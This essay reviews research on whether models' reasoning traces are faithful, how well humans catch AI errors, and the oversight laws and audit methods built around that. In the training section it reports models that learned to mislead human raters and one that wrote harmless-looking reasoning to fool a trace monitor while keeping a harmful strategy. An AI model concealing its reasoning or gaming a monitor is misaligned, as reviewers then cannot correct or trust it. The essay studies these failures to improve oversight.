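Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call the first case silent error correction. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the hypotenuse as 16 cm instead of 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the legs and gets the correct answer, 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from some computation that the trace leaves out. A careful reader can at least see that the trace gives two different lengths for the hypotenuse.

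An invalid step can also produce a right answer by luck. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, the correct answer. A model that really calculated this way, and wrote the step down, would have a faithful trace with an invalid step. A reviewer who checked only the answer would approve a method that fails on almost every other fraction.

For a single calculation, the third claim hardly matters. If the facts are true and every step follows, the floor measures 50 square feet however the model found the number. The claim matters more when the steps support an answer without proving it, as in most medical or legal arguments, because something missing from the trace may have determined which evidence the trace includes. It also matters when someone uses the trace to predict how the model will handle the next case. A model might recommend a treatment because of an accidental pattern in its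 training data but justify it with standard medical reasoning. Reviewers could find no error in any sentence, and the model could still recommend the wrong treatment for the next patient.

### The case against traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a cue to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. In one, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it pointed to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. In another experiment, the prompt included an answer, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet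 acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Other researchers have examined a model's internal activity directly. When they added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, the model wrote a derivation that passed through 0.8 and ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined exact addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with that description, because carrying is a valid method. Barez and colleagues say that only tests with access to the model's internals can detect this kind of mismatch.

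Their definition of a faithful trace is stricter than the third claim. The steps must influence the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the trace must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness is necessary, a trace that accurately reported a wrong conversion the model had used would be unfaithful. It is more useful for a reviewer to ask separately whether the reasoning in the text is sound and whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

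Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought to find out how many researchers rely on traces as explanations. In 217 of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace reflecting the model's computation. In the first version of the study, released in 2025, they used looser criteria and counted 244. The totals are similar, but the share among papers on autonomous systems fell from 63% (17 of 27) to 38% (14 of 37), so the figures for individual fields are unreliable.

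### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments measure something narrower than faithfulness. A model computes many things in parallel, so any short text about that computation must omit some of them. A trace that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

In a repeat of the hint experiment with three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. The researchers then replaced each of these traces with three dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one, which shows that those traces had contributed to it. The researchers also altered the model to "unlearn" one step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that they could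 test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

A hint can also influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. If a prompt says that a professor favours option A, the model may write down considerations that support A, which may then lead it to answer A. Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis found effects of this kind. The written steps in such a trace did help to produce the answer, but a reviewer can't learn from the trace why the model collected arguments for A and not for B.

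Zaman and Srivastava generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a set would mention the hint. For hints from a professor, one model reached almost 90% with 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in the formatting or in metadata, extra traces made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for professor hints as a sign that single traces are incomplete, not unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, if the chance is the same each time. A reviewer normally reads one trace, and would usually see no mention of the hint from such a model.

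METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) which suggest that a trace might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, rather than as an account of its reasoning. On a long task, the model may need to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can then see. Other parts of the computation may never appear in the trace because the model doesn't need to write them down.

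The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also recommend using traces for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. They differ mainly over what the hint experiments prove. Both sides face a measurement problem, because different tests give different results on the same material. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For one type of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A figure such as "75% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test produced it.

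When a reviewer is deciding whether to sign off on an answer, what the trace omits often matters more than why. If a hidden note in a document influenced the answer, the reviewer needs to know about the note, regardless of whether its absence from the trace counts as incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

### Which sentence made the difference?

A trace could still work as an explanation if readers could see from the text how the model had used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They gave 15 grade-school mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which both solved all of them correctly. The researchers treated each sentence of the resulting 30 traces as a step.

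To measure whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, the researchers deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. They turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion. A second model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as influence and 8 or higher as no influence, and discarded the ratings in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no mistakes.

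They used these measurements to write 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a problem and the trace up to a marked target sentence. Four earlier sentences were also marked, and the reader had to choose the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, readers saw how the model's new sentence would begin.

The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for a good score. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and answered 29.0% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science or technology background did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer.

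Readers often agreed with one another, whereas the readers and researchers in Lim and colleagues' study seem to have disagreed about where the errors in the plans were. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These choices were right 40% of the time (10 of 25), according to the results section; the 42% in the abstract is not possible with 25 questions. Guessing would produce 10 or more right answers about 7% of the time, so even the popular choices were not reliably better than chance.

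Participants averaged 29% overall, but they scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is well below chance for these questions, so something in the text led readers to the wrong sentence. With only about 25 questions per model, however, the difference between the models may come from which questions were in the test.

### What deleting a sentence measures

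In one of the surprising cases, a problem asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is cheaper. The model works out that the total is $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Of the four sentences readers could choose from, the one that led to this check is the first, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model goes on to state the total. Most readers chose the line that calculates the discounted price, which matters far more to the solution but had no effect on whether the model paused to check.

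In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most readers chose the sentence that states the ratio, but the measured answer was the sentence that states Seattle's number. The readers had understood the mathematics correctly, since the multiplication needs both facts. But the trace repeats the ratio just before the target, so deleting its first mention changes nothing.

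The test therefore measures whether deleting one sentence alone changes what the model writes at one later point. It doesn't measure whether the sentence is true, whether the solution needs it, or whether deleting it would change the final answer. It can also miss the influence of information that appears twice in the trace, because deleting one copy leaves the other. And because the model always chose its most likely next word, when two sentences were almost equally likely, a deletion that barely changed the probabilities could make the model write one instead of the other.

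Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how a model uses its own text, and their results support this for individual sentences. But the results don't show that people are bad at finding errors, because every trace led to the right answer and nobody had to look for a mistake. The experiment also didn't compare model text with human writing. People might do just as badly at guessing which sentence, if deleted, would have changed what another person wrote.

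### Steps that change the outcome

A reviewer may care more about which steps decided the final answer than about which ones changed the next sentence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by having a model finish its own trace many times. They stopped the trace after each step, generated 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in the original answer. The importance of a step is the difference that it makes to this share:

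A = Q − V

The model's probability of reaching the answer is V before it writes the step and Q afterwards. The difference, A, is called the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards.

Suppose that after step 2 of the floor calculation, 92% of a model's continuations end in 50 square feet and 8% in 60. The model then writes that 60 inches is 6 feet, and 95% of continuations from there end in 60. For a trace that ends in 60, the step has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. If the model instead writes the correct conversion and all continuations end in 50, the advantage is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The researchers call a step consequential if they are confident that it changes the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1, so only the wrong conversion would count, even though solving the problem requires converting the width.

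Du and colleagues generated 1,800 solutions from each of three small Qwen3 models, using 180 mathematics problems that ranged from grade-school to competition level. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and these were hard to recognise by their wording. In one geometry solution, the model twice checks its setup for a mistake. The first check does not change the probability of its final answer, but the second finds a sign error in the position of a point, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

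The researchers then tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text, but they did not test people. The models saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole solution, which is more than a reviewer usually has. The researchers scored each model on how well its ranking put the consequential steps first. The best model without special training reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the data.

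Judges trained for this task did better, but mainly on solutions with a wrong answer. Of their top-ranked 0.5% of steps in these solutions, 55–60% were consequential, close to the limit of about 61%. In solutions with a right answer, the share was only 8–16%, although the limit was 72%. Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. An obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than a good idea, and the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the answer, which is easy to find.

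This is a problem for a reviewer who can check only a few steps and wants to choose the ones that decided the answer. It is less relevant to finding wrong steps, because a step can be wrong without affecting the answer, as when the model later corrects it.

Du and colleagues go too far in inferring that the smallest model, with its "thinking" mode on, had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. In this mode the model writes a much longer trace, and the share of solutions likely to end in the right answer from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. But a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would show the same pattern, because it too would be likely to succeed from the start. The researchers also point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

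### How training changes what readers can check

The qualities that developers reward during training can make a model's errors easier or harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers about long reading passages and its solutions to programming problems, before and after such training. The training made the outputs more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. Ordinary explanations can also make wrong answers more believable, but here the training increased the effect without anyone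 intending it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tried instead to train a model to write solutions that are easier to follow. They first found that rewarding a model only for right answers to grade-school problems made its solutions harder to follow. According to OpenAI's summary, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

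The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model wrote solutions in either a helpful role, where it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, or a sneaky role, where it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training, but they became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The method can make honest work easier to check, but it can also produce a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

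Later work has looked more at whether traces reveal what influenced the answer than at whether people catch errors in them. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of two DeepSeek models. Outputs from R1, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned hints in the prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model V3. The 59% is higher than the 39% in the experiment described earlier, which is another sign of how much these rates depend on the test. Barez and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that training for better performance makes explanations more faithful, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison they cite.

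Rewarding a model based on its reasoning trace can make the trace less informative. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which part of the reward depended on a monitor's verdict on the trace. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful strategy, so the trace showed reviewers less than it had before the training, though it was more pleasant to read. In another study, models that learned from random or corrupted traces performed about as well as models that learned from correct ones. Rewarding right answers therefore does little to make a model write valid steps, at least on tasks like those in that study.

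Long reasoning also makes the important steps harder to find. In Du and colleagues' experiment, traces in thinking mode had hundreds of steps, and only about 0.5% of the steps were consequential. The trained judges also fell further short of the best possible score on these traces than on the shorter ones.

Developers who want to know whether training has made traces harder to check need a measure that includes problems the model got wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility score from 0 to 4, based on whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the text. A trace can be legible in this sense even if it is confused, follows a wrong path or says nothing useful about the answer. The score also covers only problems that the model solved correctly. It would fall if a model drifted into gibberish or another language, but a model that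 had learned to write clear, persuasive arguments for wrong answers could still get full marks.

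## What human sign-off can guarantee

The European Union and California both have laws that require people to oversee or confirm certain AI outputs. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. An organisation could therefore appoint a reviewer, as the law requires, without knowing how many errors that reviewer misses.

### What the law asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's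 output, but this is a much weaker requirement than catching errors.

The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Someone with 20 seconds per case arguably lacks support, but the article gives no figure for time or accuracy.

Article 14 doesn't mention reasoning traces, though it refers to tools that help people interpret the output. A trace could be one of these tools, but it could also increase automation bias, since explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

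These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review (2026) identifies the package as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

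California's governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if nobody can corroborate it. The employee must receive written notice stating, among other things, that a human reviewed the decision. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

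The law does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the system played only a minor part. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules.

A larger weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner misses a third of the parcels one employee packs, and the system recommends dismissal for low output. A manager who checks the scanner records will also see low output and can honestly confirm the recommendation. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the law required an "independent investigation", which would have been more likely to expose the faulty scanner. The final law does not include that duty. It is also narrower than a bill the governor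 vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

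Green's first objection is that most evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations for release based on risk scores, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, which casts doubt on how much Article 14's provision on awareness can achieve.

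Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty systems seem safe and shift the blame when they fail. After a facial recognition match in Detroit led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than those who acted on its output.

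The objection about ability applies less to some kinds of review than to others. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't check when making the decision, such as whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. But a reviewer can check whether 60 inches is 6 feet, and the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment located most of the wrong steps in every format. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can therefore catch errors in some settings, but a legal duty to review does not show that they can do so in a particular setting.

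The objection about false security remains even if reviewers are fairly good. An agency might reject a system that gives wrong advice in 10% of cases but accept the same system with a human reviewer. If the reviewer catches 66% of the errors, 3.4% of all cases still contain an error that nobody noticed. The agency may find that acceptable, but it can't decide sensibly without an estimate of the share of errors the reviewer catches.

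Some guidance uses how often reviewers override the system to detect approval without checking. Green criticises this because people often override algorithms for the worse. The override rate is also misleading when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only 1% and may seem not to be checking, while someone who rejects 10% at random seems more active but misses nine in ten errors on average.

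Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms either. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. Under his proposal, having someone sign off on the outputs is not enough to justify using an algorithm that is too unreliable to use alone.

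### What a signature can still do

Catching errors is only one reason to keep a human signature. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight. A person may correct errors and bias, can be accountable where an AI system has no legal liability, and can bring empathy and knowledge of the circumstances to a decision. The article concludes that the Act only partly implements these aims.

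Reviewers need to know the circumstances because every step in a trace can be valid even when the trace starts from a false fact. In the bathroom floor example, a tiler who has seen the room might know that the tiles are eight inches wide, not six. Every step from 10 × 6 = 60 to 50 square feet is valid for the question as stated, but the real floor would measure about 89 square feet. Neither a better display nor a more careful reading of the trace would reveal the wrong tile size.

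A reviewer may also refuse an output without finding a wrong step. A doctor might reject a well-argued treatment plan because the patient has said that they won't take the drug. For this to work, the reviewer needs more than the right to say no. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight:

- causal power, meaning that the person can do something that averts the risk;
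- epistemic access, meaning that they know when to act and what to do;
- self-control, meaning that they are in charge of their own actions;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

Display formats, flags and critiques mainly affect what a reviewer can know about a model's output. They do little for a reviewer whose manager reverses every refusal, or for one who loses pay for taking too long.

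Green's Detroit example most directly challenges the argument that sign-off provides accountability. A signature identifies someone who can explain the decision, and that person may take more care because of it. But holding reviewers responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of finding is unfair and probably useless as a deterrent. An organisation could reduce this problem by recording what the signer had time to check and who set the time limit. A manager who allowed one minute for a 156-sentence trace would then share responsibility for what the reviewer missed.

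### What a second reviewer adds

If one signature is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to require two. Article 14 does this for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

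Suppose two reviewers each catch 66% of errors, roughly the rate at which Zhou and colleagues' plain-text readers located the wrong step. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.34 × 0.34 = 11.6% of the time, so together they catch about 88%.

Independence here means that one reviewer missing an error does not change the chance that the other will miss it. This is unlikely, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching an easy one and a 37% chance of catching a hard one. One reviewer still catches 66% on average. Two reviewers together catch 99.8% of the easy errors but only 60.3% of the hard ones, or about 80% overall.

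| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard | 66% obvious, 34% invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Two | 88% | 80% | 66% |
| Three | 96% | 87% | 66% |

Three reviewers catch slightly fewer errors in the mixed case than two catch when all errors are equally hard. In the last column, every reviewer catches the same errors and misses the rest, so adding reviewers doesn't catch any more.

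The general rule for two equally skilled reviewers is

share of errors both miss = m² + v

where m is the average chance of missing an error and v is the variance of that chance from one error to another. In the mixed case, m is 0.34 and the chances of a miss, 5% and 63%, each lie 0.29 from the average. The share missed is therefore 0.34² + 0.29² = 0.20. The variance term represents the reviewers' shared blind spots.

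The first reviewer catches most of the easy errors, so the second sees mainly hard ones. In the mixed case, 93% of the errors the first reviewer misses are hard, and the second catches only 41% of all the missed errors. An organisation that tested both reviewers on ordinary material would expect the second to catch 66%.

Reading separately does not remove shared blind spots. Two reviewers will both miss a misquoted theorem if neither knows the original, and both will confirm the warehouse dismissal if they use the same scanner records. Choosing reviewers who find different errors hard to catch helps more. If the second reviewer caught 37% of the errors that are easy for the first and 95% of the hard ones, the pair would catch about 97%, although each would still average 66% alone. For example, one person could check the facts against the original documents while another checks the calculations.

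A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 8% of sound outputs, and either can block an output, the pair blocks 15.4% of sound outputs. In 1,000 outputs with ten errors, the second reviewer in the mixed case catches about 1.4 more errors and adds about 73 false alarms. Requiring both reviewers to object would cut false alarms to 0.6%, but the pair would then catch only 52% of errors, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone.

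People may also read less carefully when they know someone else will check. If each reviewer's hit rate fell from 66% to about 42%, two independent reviewers together would catch no more errors than one careful reviewer would.

### Measuring review with planted errors

An organisation needs to know its reviewers' hit rate to use any of these calculations. The laboratory figures can't be used for this, because they come from different readers and material, with a much higher share of errors. Airport security has a way to measure hit rates during normal work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners learn that the threat was not real only after they respond. The airport can then count how many of these threats each group of screeners caught.

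An organisation that reviews reasoning traces could insert errors into copies of outputs that experts have confirmed as sound, then mix those copies into the normal queue. Reviewers would know about the practice but not which items were altered. The system would have to withdraw every altered copy after review so that none reached a customer.

Suppose the organisation plants 100 errors among 10,000 real outputs and reviewers catch 66 of them. The estimated hit rate is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 75%. Reviewers also flag 330 of the real outputs, and investigation confirms an error in 130 of those. If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, the real outputs contained about 130 / 0.66 = 197 errors, and reviewers missed about 67 of them. About 0.7% of the approved outputs would then be wrong.

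The estimate depends heavily on the planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, the 130 they caught would imply a total of 325, and about 2% of approved outputs would be wrong. An organisation could also improve its published hit rate by planting only easy errors. Someone outside the review team should therefore choose which errors to plant, preferably by copying mistakes the model has made before. Experts should also re-examine a random sample of approved outputs, since planted errors can't reveal a type of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

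A useful public report on the review process would contain at least four figures.

| Figure | How to measure it | Value in the example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of planted errors that reviewers flag | 66% | Shows how many errors get through |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound outputs that reviewers flag | 2.0% (200 of about 9,800) | Exposes a high hit rate that comes from objecting to everything |
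| Error share | Confirmed real errors divided by the hit rate, with expert checks of a random sample | 2.0% | Shows how much an approval is worth |
| Time per item | Time from opening an output to the decision | Not part of the example | Reveals approvals too fast for anyone to have read the text |

The organisation should break down the hit rate by type of error, because an average of 66% could hide a type that reviewers never catch. Comparing hit rates at the start and end of a shift would show whether tiredness matters. The figures would be more reliable for a whole team than for one person, because a reviewer whose true rate is 66% could easily catch five or eight out of ten planted errors by chance.

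Planted errors can also show whether a second signature is worthwhile. If two reviewers each catch 66% of the planted errors and their misses are independent, both should catch the same error about 44% of the time. In the mixed case with easy and hard errors, both catch it 52% of the time. Chance could explain a difference this large with 100 planted errors, but seldom would with 400.

Planting errors also makes them more common, which may itself raise the hit rate. So an organisation that tests its reviewers for one month and then stops can't assume that the rate will stay the same.

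### What proof-checking software takes over

For some mathematics, software can check every step. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. Its accuracy does not decline over long proofs, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the writing is or whether the model's reasoning trace was faithful.

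The software checks the proof of the formal statement it receives, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. In the bathroom floor example, Lean would reject the claim that 60 divided by 12 is 6. But suppose the model misreads the question and writes the width as 12 tiles. The width is then 72 inches, or 6 feet, and the area is 60 square feet. Lean would accept a proof of this result because the arithmetic is correct for a floor 12 tiles wide.

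Errors in definitions can be harder to notice. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the conjecture would have a one-line proof, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a statement with a minus sign may mean something different from the same statement in a textbook.

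A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof. Software can list the axioms a proof uses and any steps its author left unproved, but a person usually has to judge whether the original problem allows the theorem's assumptions.

This still greatly reduces the reviewer's work. A formal proof may run to thousands of lines, while the statement and its new definitions may take up a page. The reviewer compares that page with the original question instead of looking for a wrong step in the whole proof. This task resembles checking for a wrong context value, but the display experiments did not test how well people do it with formal statements. A second reviewer would be especially useful if they wrote their own formal version from the original question, because comparing the two versions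 could expose a misreading that both the model and the first reviewer missed.

Lean can't check most professional reasoning. Nobody has a complete set of axioms for whether a contract is fair or a patient should have surgery. Parts of these arguments, such as a drug dose or a tax calculation, may be suitable for formal checks, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest.

### The 722 manuscripts

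On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote during an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. They are grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the results.

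Many, but not all, of the proofs come with Lean versions. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean version could contain problems, and it will publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. The release includes shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, so mathematicians have to work from the finished proof for nearly all of the results.

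The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. Lean catches sign errors in the steps it checks, unless the formal statement contains the same error.

Of the 722 manuscripts in the release, 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised. This is not the percentage that contain errors, because nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day and some of the revisions may not have corrected an error. The true percentage could be much higher, and nobody has measured how often readers of these manuscripts notice the mistakes in them.

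About 42% of main results have a formal version, according to Techno-Science. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean version and about 216 do not. Experts have to check the proofs of those 216 themselves. At one week per result, that would take one mathematician more than four years, and a difficult proof can take far longer than a week.

For the other 156, mathematicians can start by comparing the formal statement with the problem the model was supposed to solve. They also have to find out whether the result is new and whether it matters, which Lean can't check. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. International Business Times reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Without them,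 a reader can compare a formal statement with the published problem but can't check whether a mismatch came from how OpenAI worded the problem for the model.
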